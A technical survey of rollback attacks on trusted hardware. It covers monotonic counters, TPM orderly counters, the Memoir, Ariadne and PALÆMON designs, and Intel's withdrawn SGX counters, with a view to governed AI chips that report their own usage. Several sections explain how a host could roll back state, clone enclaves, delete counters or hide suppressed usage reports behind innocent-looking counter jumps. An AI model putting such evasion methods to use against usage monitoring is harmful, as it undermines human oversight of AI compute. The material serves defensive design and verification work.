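# Monotonic counters, state rollback and reporting gaps in trusted hardware

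## Sealed state, monotonic counters and rollback

Trusted hardware consists of processors and security chips that run code and hold keys out of reach of the people who operate the machine. Cloud customers use it to process medical records or run AI models on computers that belong to someone else. A long-standing weakness is that the hardware can keep data secret and unaltered but still accept an out-of-date copy as current. Deliberately supplying such a copy is called a rollback attack. The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a stored number that software can raise but never lower or reset.

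This weakness matters outside the cloud because some proposals for governing AI depend on hardware that counts its own activity. Here, a governed chip is an AI accelerator that must report its use, or operate within limits, under a law, licence or agreement. Whoever reads its reports will eventually have to decide how to interpret a count that falls or repeats, or a report that never arrives.

### Running code on someone else's machine

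A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area in which code runs protected from the machine's operating system. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes how the processor reads encrypted data from main memory, decrypts it with a key specific to the running workload, works on it in isolation, and encrypts the result before it leaves the processor. Intel's SGX does this for a single program, called an enclave. Newer designs, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software in without rewriting it. TEEs are designed so that the customer need not trust the host, which is everything around the trusted hardware, including the rest of the machine, its software and its operator.

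Remote attestation gives a distant customer a reason to believe that the TEE is there. The hardware produces a report with a hash of the running code (a short fingerprint that changes if the code does), the processor model, the firmware version and an identifier, and signs it with a key held in the chip. The chip's maker has signed that key. The customer checks the chain of signatures back to the maker, then compares the hash with the expected one. To rule out a replayed old report, the customer can first send a nonce, a random value used once, and check that the signed report contains it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses the usual names for these roles: the device is the attester, its signed statement is evidence, and the party that appraises the evidence is the verifier.

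An enclave's protected memory is lost when the enclave stops or crashes, as Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*. Data that must outlast the enclave therefore has to be stored outside it, on a disk that the host controls. Sealing protects this data. The processor derives a key from its own secret and the enclave's identity, the enclave encrypts and authenticates its data under that key, and the host stores the result without being able to read or alter it. On SGX, the identity can be the hash of the code or, more loosely, the developer's identity, according to Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*. In either case, only the same physical platform can open the data again.

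### Why a valid copy may be an old one

Authentication in sealing means a tag, a short value computed from the data and the secret key. If the host changes one bit, the tag no longer fits. But a tag that fitted on Monday still fits on Friday, because neither the sealed copy nor the key has changed in between. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (2025) puts the limit exactly: after a restart the TEE can check that it wrote the sealed state at some time in the past, and cannot determine whether that state is the most recent version. What is missing is freshness, the assurance that a piece of data is the latest one and not a replay. (Writing a date into the data would not supply it. A restarted enclave has no record of when it last saved.)

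Brandenburger and colleagues reject having the enclave keep a hash of its latest state for comparison, because the hash sits in volatile memory and is lost along with that state. If the hash is stored on disk, the host can replace it with the other files. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between online and offline rollback. A program can catch an *online* rollback, attempted while it runs, by checking what it reads against values in its memory. In an *offline* rollback, the attacker crashes the TEE first, and the restarted program cannot distinguish the old disk from one left by an accidental crash.

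Attestation doesn't rule out rollback either. A report can carry a fresh nonce, a valid signature and the correct code hash even if the program is using last month's data, because the nonce only shows that the report itself is recent.

### A balance paid out twice

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, an enclave that enforces an account balance. The enclave seals the starting balance of 300 and hands the sealed copy to the host. It pays 100 to one user and seals the new balance of 200, then pays 200 to a second user and seals a balance of 0.

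The host, which has kept all three copies, now restarts the enclave and supplies the first one. Because the copy is genuine, the enclave unseals it, reads a balance of 300, and pays 100 to a third user. It has now paid out 400 from an account that never held more than 300, and the host can repeat the attack indefinitely. The host does this without breaking any encryption, learning a key or changing the enclave's code.

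Rollback also threatens systems that do not handle money. Chu and colleagues describe a program that blocks an account after ten wrong password guesses and stores the count on disk. An attacker who restores an earlier copy of the disk after each batch of guesses can keep guessing without limit. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that answers questions about sensitive records under differential privacy. The system adds random noise to each answer, and each answer uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. An attacker who repeatedly rolls back the budget can ask the same question many times, get new noise each time, and average the noise away. *Chimera* (2026) describes a machine in a voting protocol that may vote again if it is returned to its state before the first vote.

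In each of these cases, the program enforces a limit by checking its record of what it has already done. A cap on how much computing a governed chip may do would work the same way. Rollback can also do harm when there is no limit to evade. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), which describes a storage system for confidential virtual machines, notes that an old copy of an AI model's weights may bring back a backdoor that its owner had removed.

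### Comparing the state with a counter

The defence gives the enclave one small thing that survives a restart and that the host cannot turn back. Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, describe the simple version:

1. When its state changes, the enclave raises the trusted counter by one.
2. It writes the new counter value into the state and seals the two together.
3. It hands the sealed copy to the host for storage.
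4. At the next start-up it unseals whatever copy the host supplies, reads the trusted counter, and compares the two numbers. If they are equal it carries on. If they differ it refuses the copy.

Applied to the account, with the counter at 1 when the enclave first seals its state, the check works out like this:

| Event | Trusted counter | Balance | Sealed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account opens | 1 | 300 | 300, marked 1 |
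| Enclave pays 100 | 2 | 200 | 200, marked 2 |
| Enclave pays 200 | 3 | 0 | 0, marked 3 |
| Host restarts the enclave and supplies the first copy | 3 | none: the enclave refuses, since 1 is not 3 | none |

The host cannot relabel the first copy as number 3, because the label is inside the seal. Trusted storage is scarce and slow, but it only needs to hold a single number, so the state itself can be kept in ordinary storage.

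The enclave has to raise the counter before it releases anything of value. If it paid first and raised the counter afterwards, the host could cut the power in between, keep the payment, and restart the enclave from a copy that still matched the counter. Kirschte and colleagues go further and raise the counter before the enclave even begins the computation. They criticise an earlier design, ElephantDP, for updating its record only after the computation. An attacker could request a computation, measure how long it took, kill the enclave before it saved anything, and repeat the measurement without limit, learning a little about the data each time. Their own record is a running hash of all inputs, which serves the same purpose as a counter. Raising the counter first has a drawback, since a crash before the new copy reaches the disk leaves the enclave with no copy it will accept. Memoir was built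 to solve this problem.

The check also only detects a rollback and cannot undo it. In the last row of the table, the enclave has refused a false balance but has not recovered the true one, and if the host has deleted the third copy, nobody can recover it. Chu and colleagues describe this kind of detection as turning a rollback attack into a denial of service. A denial of service is bad for a bank, but better than paying out the same money twice.

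### What the counter has to withstand

Rollback protection therefore depends on the counter. The host must not be able to lower, reset or erase it, and its value must survive loss of power. Keeping the counter encrypted in ordinary storage would leave it open to the same rollback attack. *Opal* (2026), a design for private memory in AI assistants, notes that the storage provider could replay an older counter together with the matching older record.

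The path between the enclave and the counter also needs protection, as Brandenburger and colleagues stipulate. Otherwise the host could answer the enclave's query with a number of its choosing, without changing the counter. Other software on the machine should have no access to the counter, since a stray increment would make the enclave reject its own latest state.

Counter substitution is easier to overlook. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes a case where an operator moves an enclave to another machine but leaves its counter behind. On the first machine, the enclave had sealed many versions of its state, and the counter had risen with each one. On the second machine, a new counter stands at 1. The host supplies version 1 of the state, and the enclave accepts it because the numbers match, even though neither counter ever went down. A counter value is therefore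 meaningful only together with the identity of its counter, both for an enclave reading its disk and for a verifier reading reports.

Only some hardware meets these demands. *CRISP* (2024) lists some SGX processors, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM, a separate security chip found in many computers), and a protected region in certain flash memories. Confidential virtual machines, now the dominant form of TEE in the cloud, have no such counter of their own. Sommer and colleagues therefore place the counter with an outside party that the customer trusts, so each update requires a trip across the network.

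### Replay and cloning

A rollback differs from the older replay attack, in which someone records a message and sends it again. The recipient of a replayed message can check its own records and reject a payment order it has already carried out. In a rollback, as Parno and colleagues stress, the attacker reverts the recipient's own state, which erases the record of the first payment. Numbering the messages therefore does not protect a recipient that keeps its list of received numbers on the host's disk.

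Cloning means running two or more instances of the same enclave at once. The host might start two instances from the newest sealed copy and send some customers to one and some to the other. Because that copy is current at start-up, both instances pass the check in step 4. Briongos and colleagues found applications that were vulnerable to cloning even though they used counters. Rollback and cloning can both produce a forking attack, in which different parties see different histories of what they believe is one program.

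### What the host is allowed to do

Most work in this field uses the same harsh threat model. In this model, the host can read, delete and replace anything on disk, and can keep every old version. It decides when an enclave runs and can stop the enclave between any two steps. It also controls the power and can delay, reorder, drop or repeat any network message. The hardware works as its maker intended, and the host cannot break the cryptography.

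This literature offers no guarantee that the device will keep running. Parno and colleagues exclude denial of service because the adversary could always turn the computer off, and Kirschte and colleagues say that general guarantees of availability are not possible when the host can stop the TEE at will. A counter can stop an enclave from acting on old state, but it cannot ensure that the enclave acts or that a report arrives.

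Physical attacks are usually outside the threat model as well. ANSSI observes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude them from their security targets, and it concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. A cloud customer may reasonably assume that the provider will not probe the circuit board. That assumption seems weaker for a governed chip, because its owner has physical access to it and may be the party the reports are about.

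### Five patterns in numbered reports

A remote verifier never sees the sealed state. It sees attested reports, which are statements about the device signed with a key in its hardware. It can ask for each report to include a sequence number that rises by one with each report, and perhaps a counter value that rises with each event the device is supposed to record. *AMORT-V1* (2026) describes tests of one such scheme for industrial controllers. Over 150 rollback trials, a version that reserved its sequence numbers without a hardware counter re-issued 19,200 numbers, while a version tied to a TPM stopped the reuse. In tests that cut off a device at unpredictable moments, two interrupted reporting periods lost 22 and 34 records.

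A verifier may meet five patterns:

- *Regression*: a report carries a lower counter value than an earlier report did, such as 57 after 60.
- *Duplicate*: two different reports carry the same counter value.
- *Jump*: the counter advances by more than the reported events can explain, say by ten when the reports account for three.
- *Gap*: one or more sequence numbers are missing between reports that did arrive, as when 14 follows 11.
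- *Silence*: no further reports arrive after some point, so that nothing later shows what is missing.

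## TPM counters and the crash problem: Memoir

TPMs were badly suited to keeping a trusted counter, though they were the obvious place for one because more than 200 million computers contained a TPM when Parno and colleagues published Memoir in 2011. TPM 1.2, the version of the standard then in use, required at least four monotonic counters per chip, but a chip only had to sustain one increment every five seconds. The standard also required just 1,280 bytes of non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power), and the system used some of that itself. Designers could count on about 100,000 writes before the memory wore out, a limit that a program writing once a second would reach in less than 28 hours.

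A single increment took between 30 and 68 milliseconds on the three TPMs that Parno and colleagues measured. The Infineon chip allowed only one increment every 3.55 seconds, and the Atmel chip one every 4.12 seconds. The STMicro chip seemed to have no rate limit, contrary to the standard, so software could in principle drive its counter to the maximum. The counter might then stop working, or it might roll over, which would look like a regression to a verifier.

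Segall points out in *Other TPM Features* that TPM 1.2 also could not report a signed counter value to an outside verifier. Its counters were therefore useful only for checks inside the machine. TPM 2.0 has a command that signs counter values.

### Creating and deleting a counter in TPM 2.0

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, specifies the rules for the newer counters in *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019). Software creates a counter by reserving a slot, called an index, in non-volatile memory. The counter is 64 bits long, and only the increment command can change it.

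A new counter has no value until its first increment, when the TPM sets it higher than any value a counter of the same name has ever had on that chip. A host therefore cannot delete a counter at 5,000 and recreate it at 1, because the replacement will start at 5,001 or higher.

To do this, a TPM need only store the largest value that any deleted counter had reached. *NV Indexes*, a book chapter on these memory slots, describes a stricter version that also takes existing counters into account. Either way, a new counter may start at 5,001 because an unrelated counter once reached 5,000. A verifier who receives 5,001 in a device's first report should not assume that 5,000 events are missing.

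Deleting a counter can still prevent an enclave from starting. If the enclave's sealed state carries the number 5,000, no counter will match it. The Trusted Computing Group allows a counter that nobody can delete, but the TPM's owner cannot create one because that requires a separate authorisation that belongs to the platform.

### Orderly counters and the innocent jump

Writing to non-volatile memory at every increment wears it out. TPM 2.0 therefore offers "orderly" counters, which do most of their counting in RAM. The TPM copies the value to non-volatile memory when it shuts down cleanly and each time the count reaches a multiple of a fixed block size. If the power fails, the value in RAM is lost and the saved copy may be out of date. At the next start, the TPM moves the counter to the top of the current block so that it can never repeat a value it has already reported. The top of the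 block is the highest value the counter could have reached without triggering another save.

The manufacturer chooses the block size. A TPM header file in iPXE, an open-source program for booting computers over a network, uses eight bits, which gives blocks of 256 values. With that setting, a counter that starts at 1,000 after a clean shutdown might behave as follows:

| Event | Counter in RAM | Saved copy |
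|---|---|---|
| TPM starts after a clean shutdown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Device records 7 events | 1,007 | 1,000 |
| Power fails and the TPM restarts | 1,023 | 1,000 |
| Device records 1 event | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Device records 5 events | 1,029 | 1,024 |
| Power fails and the TPM restarts | 1,279 | 1,024 |
| Device records 1 event | 1,280 | 1,280 |

The TPM sets the lowest eight bits of the saved copy to one, which turns 1,000 into 1,023. A verifier who gets a report after each event will see 1,007 followed by 1,024, a jump of 17. After the second power cut, the counter goes from 1,029 to 1,280, a jump of 251. In both cases there was only one new event, and nobody had hidden anything.

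The size of an innocent jump depends on the chip. In the Trusted Computing Group's example, with blocks of 4,096, a saved value of 95,137 becomes 98,303. The specification permits blocks as large as 2³², or about four billion values. Software can read a TPM's block size, and a verifier would need to know it before judging any jump. Some chips may not skip at all in the same circumstances. A code change in ChromiumOS's *tpm2* preserves orderly counters across a TPM reset, and its developers tested it by incrementing a counter, forcing a reset and checking that the value was preserved.

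The skip also lets a dishonest host hide suppressed reports. Suppose the device in the table had recorded 205 events after reaching 1,024, instead of 5. The counter would have stood at 1,229 when the power failed, and the TPM would still have restarted it at 1,279. A host that suppressed the reports of those extra 200 events and then cut the power would leave the same reading as an honest host that lost power by accident. The counts of resets and restarts in a TPM's signed statements can help to show that a power cycle took place, but they do not show the counter's value when the power failed.

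### A crash between two writes

Orderly counters can also make an enclave reject current state at start-up. If an enclave had sealed its latest state with the number 1,007, it would find the counter at 1,023 after the power cut and refuse the copy. An ordinary counter avoids the skip because the TPM saves it at every increment. But the counter is in the TPM and the sealed state is on the disk, so a crash can still leave them mismatched if power fails after one has changed and before the other has.

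The order of the two changes matters, as a limit on password guesses shows. Parno and colleagues built PassProtect, a program that guards a secret behind a short password. After three wrong guesses, it accepts only a second, much stronger password. (Memoir predates SGX and calls such a protected program a module, which plays the same role as an enclave.) Suppose the short password is a four-digit code, the trusted counter stands at 7, and the sealed copy marked 7 records no wrong guesses.

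If the module raises the counter first, a crash can permanently lock out an honest owner. For example, the owner might mistype the code, and the power might fail after the counter goes to 8 but before the copy marked 8 reaches the disk. Every copy is then marked 7 or lower, so the module will reject them all.

Saving the state first avoids this. The module seals a copy marked 8, the host stores it, and the module then raises the counter. If the power fails in between, the copy marked 7 still matches and the owner can carry on. But the host controls the power, so it can submit 0000, cut the power before the counter moves, restart from the copy marked 7, and submit 0001 with no wrong guesses on record. If the module answered before the power was cut, the host has tested 0000 without the guess being counted.

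Holding back the answer until the counter has moved doesn't fully solve the problem. Parno and colleagues considered a design of this kind, in which the module first gives the host its new state and answer in encrypted form, then reveals the answer once the host has committed to the request. The host can't read the encrypted answer, but it can see its size and how long the module took to produce it. If either suggests that the guess was wrong, the host declines to commit, and the module never records the guess.

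Another possible repair, raising the counter first and letting the host replay the last step after a crash, would let the host keep guessing codes, because the module would accept a copy that is one step behind the counter. The host submits 0000 and receives the answer "wrong". It then discards the copy marked 8, claims that there was a crash, and supplies the copy marked 7 with the guess 0001. The module is only redoing step 8, so the counter doesn't change and the host can do the same again with the next guess. At about 130 milliseconds per request, roughly what Memoir needed on its test machine, trying all 10,000 codes would take about 22 minutes.

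### Memoir-Basic: replaying only the same request

Replay is harmless if the host has to submit the same guess again. Memoir enforces this by replacing the counter with a history summary, a hash that covers every request the module has accepted. The summary H starts at zero, and after the nth request, r, it becomes:

Hₙ = Hash(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

The sign ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. A counter at 8 records only that eight requests have taken place, while the summary also fixes which requests they were and in what order. It takes up 20 bytes of the TPM's non-volatile memory, in a slot that only the module can use. In the simpler of the two designs, Memoir-Basic, a request goes through these steps:

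1. The host's software makes sure that the latest sealed copy and the new request are both on disk.
2. The module checks that the summary inside the sealed copy equals the one in protected memory.
3. It computes the next summary from the old one and the new request, and writes it to protected memory.
4. It carries out the request and returns the answer with a new sealed copy.
5. The host saves the new copy.

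If the power fails after step 3, the protected summary is one request ahead of the newest copy on disk, just as the counter was in the lockout. This time, the host can supply the old copy and the request it saved in step 1. The module hashes the old summary with that request, and if the result equals the protected summary, it carries out the request again. A host that submitted 0000 can replay 0000 as often as it likes and will get the answer "wrong" every time. If it supplies 0001 instead, the hashes differ and the module refuses.

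This only works if the module is deterministic, so that the same state and request always produce the same answer. A module that drew fresh random numbers on each replay could leak new information each time. That would defeat DiffPriv, a demonstration module that answers queries under differential privacy. Memoir therefore keeps a secret seed in the sealed state and derives all random numbers from it. A module that needs the time must receive it as part of the request. Parno and colleagues left out multithreaded programs, whose results can depend on timing, but pointed to existing techniques for making them deterministic.

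Writing the summary before carrying out the request also closes the timing loophole, because a host that crashes the machine partway through can only replay the same request.

Memoir can also supply the kind of counter that TPM 1.2 lacked. A module called TrInc keeps counters in its protected state and signs a certificate for each increment. The certificate ties the old and new values to the hash of a message. A counter can go from 7 to 8 only once, so the host can't obtain certificates that assign 8 to two different messages. A verifier can rely on this as long as the module and its signing key remain secure.

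### Memoir-Opt: two writes per boot

Memoir-Basic writes to the TPM's non-volatile memory on every request, so the chip lasts for about 100,000 requests. That is more than eleven years for a device that updates its state once an hour, but little more than a day for one that updates every second. Memoir-Opt keeps the history summary in a platform configuration register (PCR), a TPM register that can change in only two ways. A reboot sets it to zero, and an operation called extending replaces its value with a hash of the old value and some new input. Extending is almost exactly the operation needed to update the history summary, and it uses no non-volatile writes.

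The PCR loses its contents when the machine shuts down, so a small checkpoint routine must first fold the PCR's value into non-volatile memory. An attacker could cut the power before the routine runs. The PCR would then reset to zero, but the non-volatile memory would still hold the summary from the start of the session, and the sealed copy from that time would look current.

To prevent this, Memoir-Opt sets a guard bit in non-volatile memory at the first request after a boot, and the checkpoint routine clears it. If the module finds the guard bit set and the PCR at zero, the routine did not run, and the module stops. Memoir-Opt also mixes a secret into every PCR extension so that the attacker, who doesn't know the secret, can't rebuild an old summary from the old requests.

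Setting the guard bit and saving the checkpoint are the only two writes per boot. Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would then last over 136 years, which corresponds to one boot a day.

An accidental power cut leaves the same traces as this attack, with the guard bit set and the PCR at zero, so Memoir-Opt needs an uninterruptible power supply. This is a backup battery that warns the machine and keeps it running while the checkpoint completes. The checkpoint took about 102 milliseconds in tests, so the battery doesn't have to last long. An operating system crash needs a different trigger for the checkpoint, in firmware that can take control from a frozen system. Parno and colleagues describe how to install this trigger but did not build it into their prototype, so their tests do not show that the checkpoint would run reliably in a real crash.

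Memoir suggests improving the TPM by adding a small amount of RAM and a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the RAM's contents when the power goes out. Such a chip would keep the exact value through a power cut, whereas an orderly counter keeps only an upper bound.

### What Memoir costs, and what its proof covers

Parno and colleagues timed 1,000 requests to a module that did nothing except carry one kilobyte of state. Launching the module took about 50 milliseconds, and encrypting and authenticating its state added 7. Rollback protection with Memoir-Basic added another 76 milliseconds: 43 to write the request to an ordinary hard disk and 33 to update the TPM. Memoir-Opt avoided the TPM write but had to read and extend the PCR, for a net saving of 17 milliseconds. More than half of the overhead came from the disk, so a solid-state drive would cut it substantially.

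The security argument rests on a computer-checked proof with 74 named theorems and 5,816 steps. It starts from an idealised system in which each new state follows from the one before. It then shows that every possible execution of Memoir-Basic corresponds to a legal history of that system, even if an attacker fills the machine's memory with almost arbitrary data before the module starts. A further proof shows that Memoir-Opt behaves like Memoir-Basic, even if the attacker extends the PCR.

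The proof covers the design, not the 1,831 lines of new code in the trusted part of the prototype. It shows safety, meaning that the module never accepts a false history, but it does not show that an honest owner will always get the module running again.

### Ariadne: one bit per update

Memoir-Basic replaces a 160-bit hash at every request, which changes about half of the bits on average. Strackx and Piessens (2016) sought to minimize these changes, and their USENIX Security Symposium paper, *Ariadne*, presents a scheme that flips a single bit of non-volatile memory per state update.

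Any scheme must flip at least one bit of the protected memory per update, because otherwise the module couldn't distinguish the new state from the old one after a restart. Ordinary binary counting can flip more. Going from 7 to 8, for example, turns 0111 into 1000 and flips four bits. A Gray code flips only one bit each time, because it orders binary numbers so that neighbours always differ in one bit. In the standard version, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100.

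Ariadne keeps the guarantees that made Memoir useful. An old state cannot pass for a fresh one, a module that has accepted an input either continues with that input or never advances, and a sudden power loss does not leave the system permanently stuck. Ariadne also flips fewer bits, and the reduced wear matters most for cheap devices whose memory wears out quickly.

### PALÆMON: every crash counts as an attack

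Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Management as a Service*, dropped the goal of surviving crashes. Their system, PALÆMON, runs in an SGX enclave and gives applications encryption keys and other secrets. One of the use cases behind it came from a company that sells machine-learning software and may want to limit how many models a client trains with it. A rollback would let the client get around that limit.

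PALÆMON keeps a version number in its encrypted database and compares it with a hardware counter. If both are at 12 after a clean shutdown, then at the next start PALÆMON checks that they match, raises the counter to 13, and only then accepts requests. The database stays at version 12 during the run, however many updates it receives, and moves to 13 as the last step of a clean shutdown. After a crash, the database is at 12 and the counter is at 13, so PALÆMON exits as soon as it restarts. The same comparison detects a second copy of the service. If two instances start from version 12, the counter reaches 14, and the instance that reads 14 exits.

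While it runs, PALÆMON is therefore in the same position as the password module that had raised its counter but not yet saved its state. In return, it needs to raise the hardware counter only once per run, so the slowness and wear of Intel's counters hardly matter. Gregor and colleagues justify the risk by assuming well-maintained machines with backup power, where unplanned outages are rare and another instance of the service can take over. They say that guaranteeing both freshness and availability remained unfinished work.

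PALÆMON offers a less drastic option for the applications it serves. In strict mode, an application that did not exit properly can restart only after a board of stakeholders approves a change to its security policy. An innocent crash then causes delay and paperwork, but the application's data survives.

TPM 2.0 chips also penalize sudden power loss, though much less severely. In *tpm*, a change to the Linux kernel, Zimmerman explains that a TPM that loses power without a shutdown command adds one to its count of failed password attempts, and that a high enough count locks the user out. The chip probably does this because someone could otherwise cut the power to erase a failed guess. The change makes Linux send the shutdown command so that ordinary reboots don't add to the count.

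The designs compare as follows:

| Design | After a sudden power cut | What the host gains by causing one | Use of protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter first, exact match | May refuse every copy for good | No retries | One increment per update |
| Counter first, replay with any request | Resumes | Unlimited retries | One increment per update |
| Memoir-Basic | Resumes by repeating the last request | The same answer again | One write per request |
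| Memoir-Opt | Resumes only if the checkpoint ran | The same answer again | Two writes per boot |
| Ariadne | Resumes | No choice of a new input | One bit flip per update |
| PALÆMON | Instance will not restart | No retries | One increment per run |

A power cut without warning permanently disables Memoir-Opt, which makes it closer to PALÆMON than to Memoir-Basic in this respect. Memoir-Opt and PALÆMON make sense in a data centre with backup power and trained staff. They would be a poor choice for a device with an unreliable power supply, where Memoir-Basic or Ariadne would lose less.

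A host can disable even Memoir-Basic by deleting the newest sealed copy, just as completely as a badly timed crash disables the simple counter. If the operator of a governed chip reports that a power failure left the chip unable to start, the lockout is no evidence for or against that account.

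## Intel SGX platform counters and their removal

SGX cannot keep a count across restarts on its own. Intel supplied a counter from another part of the computer, then withdrew it on Linux a few years later. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, Intel's 2017 white paper on the service by Cen and Zhang, gives digital rights management as a typical use, such as limiting how many times someone can play a media file.

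The counter depended on the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), a small embedded computer in the chipset of Intel-based laptops and desktops. The CSME runs its own firmware, separately from the main processor. It has a battery-backed clock and a small amount of storage that Intel describes as replay-protected.

### How an enclave reached its counter

Application enclaves did not deal with the CSME directly. Intel put its own enclave, the Platform Services Enclave (PSE), in between, so that many applications could share the CSME's limited storage. The connection took three steps to set up:

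1. The PSE proved to an Intel server that it was genuine and up to date, and received a certificate. It then paired with the CSME, which already held a key that Intel had installed during manufacture. The two checked each other's credentials and agreed on shared secrets, and the PSE generated a random number, the pairing nonce, to identify the pairing. They normally did this only once.
2. Each time the PSE started, it used the shared secrets to open a secure session with the CSME.
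3. The application enclave opened its own session with the PSE. Each sent the other a hardware-generated report showing that both were running on the same machine.

The host's software carried these messages but could not alter them undetected. The application enclave could now create, read, increment and delete counters. The PSE gave each new counter a unique ID and a rule limiting which enclaves could use it, based on their code or their developer's signing key.

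The PSE kept the counter values in a database arranged as a hash tree. Each counter was a leaf, each node above held a hash of the two nodes below it, and a single hash at the top covered the whole database. The PSE sent only this top hash to the CSME. To check a counter, the PSE recomputed the hashes from that leaf upwards and compared the result with the CSME's copy. After an increment, it sent the CSME a new top hash. If the host restored an old database, its top hash would no longer match the CSME's copy.

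The top hash also covered the pairing nonce and a random number from the CSME. The CSME replaced this number whenever it detected that its storage might have lost replay protection. If either value changed, the PSE discarded the database and started an empty one, so every application on the machine lost its counters.

### Slow counters and worn-out flash

Matetic and colleagues tested the service for their 2017 work on ROTE. An increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer model, and a read took 60 to 140. Even the fastest machine was limited to about 12 increments a second. The TPMs that Parno and colleagues had timed six years earlier took less time per increment than that machine.

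The underlying storage was flash memory that the machine also used for its BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. It became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. The lifetime of a counter therefore depended heavily on how often a program used it:

| Rate of increments | Calculation | Time until the memory wears out |
|---|---|---|
| One every 250 ms | 1,050,000 × 0.25 s = 262,500 s | About 3 days |
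| One a minute | 1,050,000 min ≈ 729 days | About 2 years |
| One an hour | 1,050,000 h = 43,750 days | About 120 years |

The service could have supported a licence renewed every month, but not a log with an entry for every request to a busy AI model.

The wear was probably shared between applications, because creating, deleting or incrementing any counter wrote a new top hash to the same storage. If so, one busy program could wear out the memory that other programs relied on. An operator could perhaps make the counters fail deliberately in a few days, and the failure would look like ordinary wear.

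The flash chip sat outside the processor, on an ordinary connection called an SPI bus, and it was a passive component that could not check who was writing to it. Matetic and colleagues were also concerned that someone with access to the circuit board might copy the chip's contents and restore them later, along with the matching database, but they did not report an attack. Cen and Zhang write that the CSME replaces its random number when it detects a loss of replay protection. They do not list the conditions it can detect, so it is unclear how well the design would have resisted an owner with the right equipment.

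### Deleting every counter at once

There were easier ways to interfere with the counters. Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling the SGX platform software or removing the BIOS battery deleted all of them. After a reinstallation, the counter service stayed unavailable until the machine could connect to an Intel server. This fits the pairing procedure, since a fresh installation would presumably need a new certificate and have to pair again with a new nonce.

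A carefully written program could withstand the deletion of its counter. Suppose an enclave allows 1,000 uses of a licensed AI model and has recorded 900 of them. Its sealed state contains the count of 900 and the counter's ID. After the host reinstalls the platform software, no counter with that ID exists, so the enclave gets an error and refuses to continue. Cen and Zhang tell developers to design for this case. The refusal also locks out honest owners who replace a flat battery. A less careful program might respond to the error by creating a new counter and accepting whatever sealed state the host supplied, which would let the host start again with all 1,000 uses.

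Even the careful program has to create a counter the first time it runs, and it can't confirm that this is the first time. The host can withhold all the sealed copies, so that the enclave finds no earlier state and creates a second counter, even if the first still exists. To prevent this, someone outside the machine has to record which counter the licence belongs to and refuse to issue it again for another.

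A recreated TPM 2.0 counter never restarts below its previous value, but a recreated SGX counter started at a default value regardless of the machine's history. A drop in a TPM counter would therefore be hard to explain innocently, while a drop in an SGX counter might only mean that someone had changed a battery. A verifier can infer little from a counter's value without knowing who can recreate the counter and at what value it would restart.

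### What a remote verifier could see

The standard evidence did not show a remote verifier whether counters had been deleted. When an application enclave connected to the PSE, it received a description of the PSE and the CSME to forward to the verifier. The description covered the PSE's code, version and signing key. For the CSME, it covered the group its key belonged to, the versions of its revocation lists, and the identity and version of the small program that handled its side of the service. Intel explains in a support article that its attestation service checked the platform services and returned the result in a field called pseManifestStatus. The field indicated whether the platform services' security properties were verified and up to date, so a machine that had just lost all its counters could still pass the check.

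The signature scheme made it harder still to follow a machine over time. Intel used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which puts many processors in a group with a single public key. A verifier can confirm that a member of the group signed a report, but not which one. A report with a counter at 3 might come from a new machine or from an old one that had lost its counters. The verifier would need another way to link reports from the same machine.

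Developers could have filled much of this gap themselves. An enclave can put data of its choice into an attested report, so it could have included the counter's ID. A verifier that had last seen counter A at 900 and now saw counter B at 1 would then know that they were different counters and not mistake the change for a regression.

The service's trusted clock could have provided another clue. With each reading, the PSE returned a value called the timer source epoch, which changed if the clock was reset, as when the battery was removed, or if the PSE paired again, as would probably happen when the software was reinstalled. If an enclave had included this value in its reports, the verifier could have detected either event but could not have distinguished a deliberate deletion from a repair.

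### When Intel removed the service

Intel's own pages give three different version numbers for the removal on Linux, partly because Intel distributes SGX software in two packages: the platform software, which runs on the user's machine, and the software development kit (SDK), which programmers use to build enclaves. The platform software's release notes of 16 January (Intel, 2020) list the removal of both parts of the PSE under version 2.7.100, by then an earlier release. From that version on, a program that requested a counter got an error code meaning that the service was unavailable. The SDK's release notes of 10 January (Intel, 2020) record that version 2.8 removed the files programmers needed to use the service.

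Intel's later support article, *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, dates the end of support on all Linux platforms to SDK 2.9. The release notes give a better account because they are more specific and were written closer to the event. According to them, the service stopped working as of platform software 2.7.100, and its programming files were removed in SDK 2.8. Both changes had happened by mid-January 2020.

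| Release for Linux | Change |
|---|---|
| Platform software 1.8 | Intel adds the service |
| Platform software 2.7.100 | Intel removes the PSE, and requests return an error |
| SDK 2.8, January 2020 | Intel removes the programming files |
| SDK 2.9 | First version that the support article lists as unsupported |

Operators who relied on the counters therefore had to choose between keeping them and installing a security update. Platform software 2.9.100 included changes to address the vulnerability CVE-2020-0551, but anyone who installed it lost access to the counter service. An enclave that required a counter check would then have rejected even its own latest state. If a verifier required both current software and a working counter, no Linux machine could have met both requirements.

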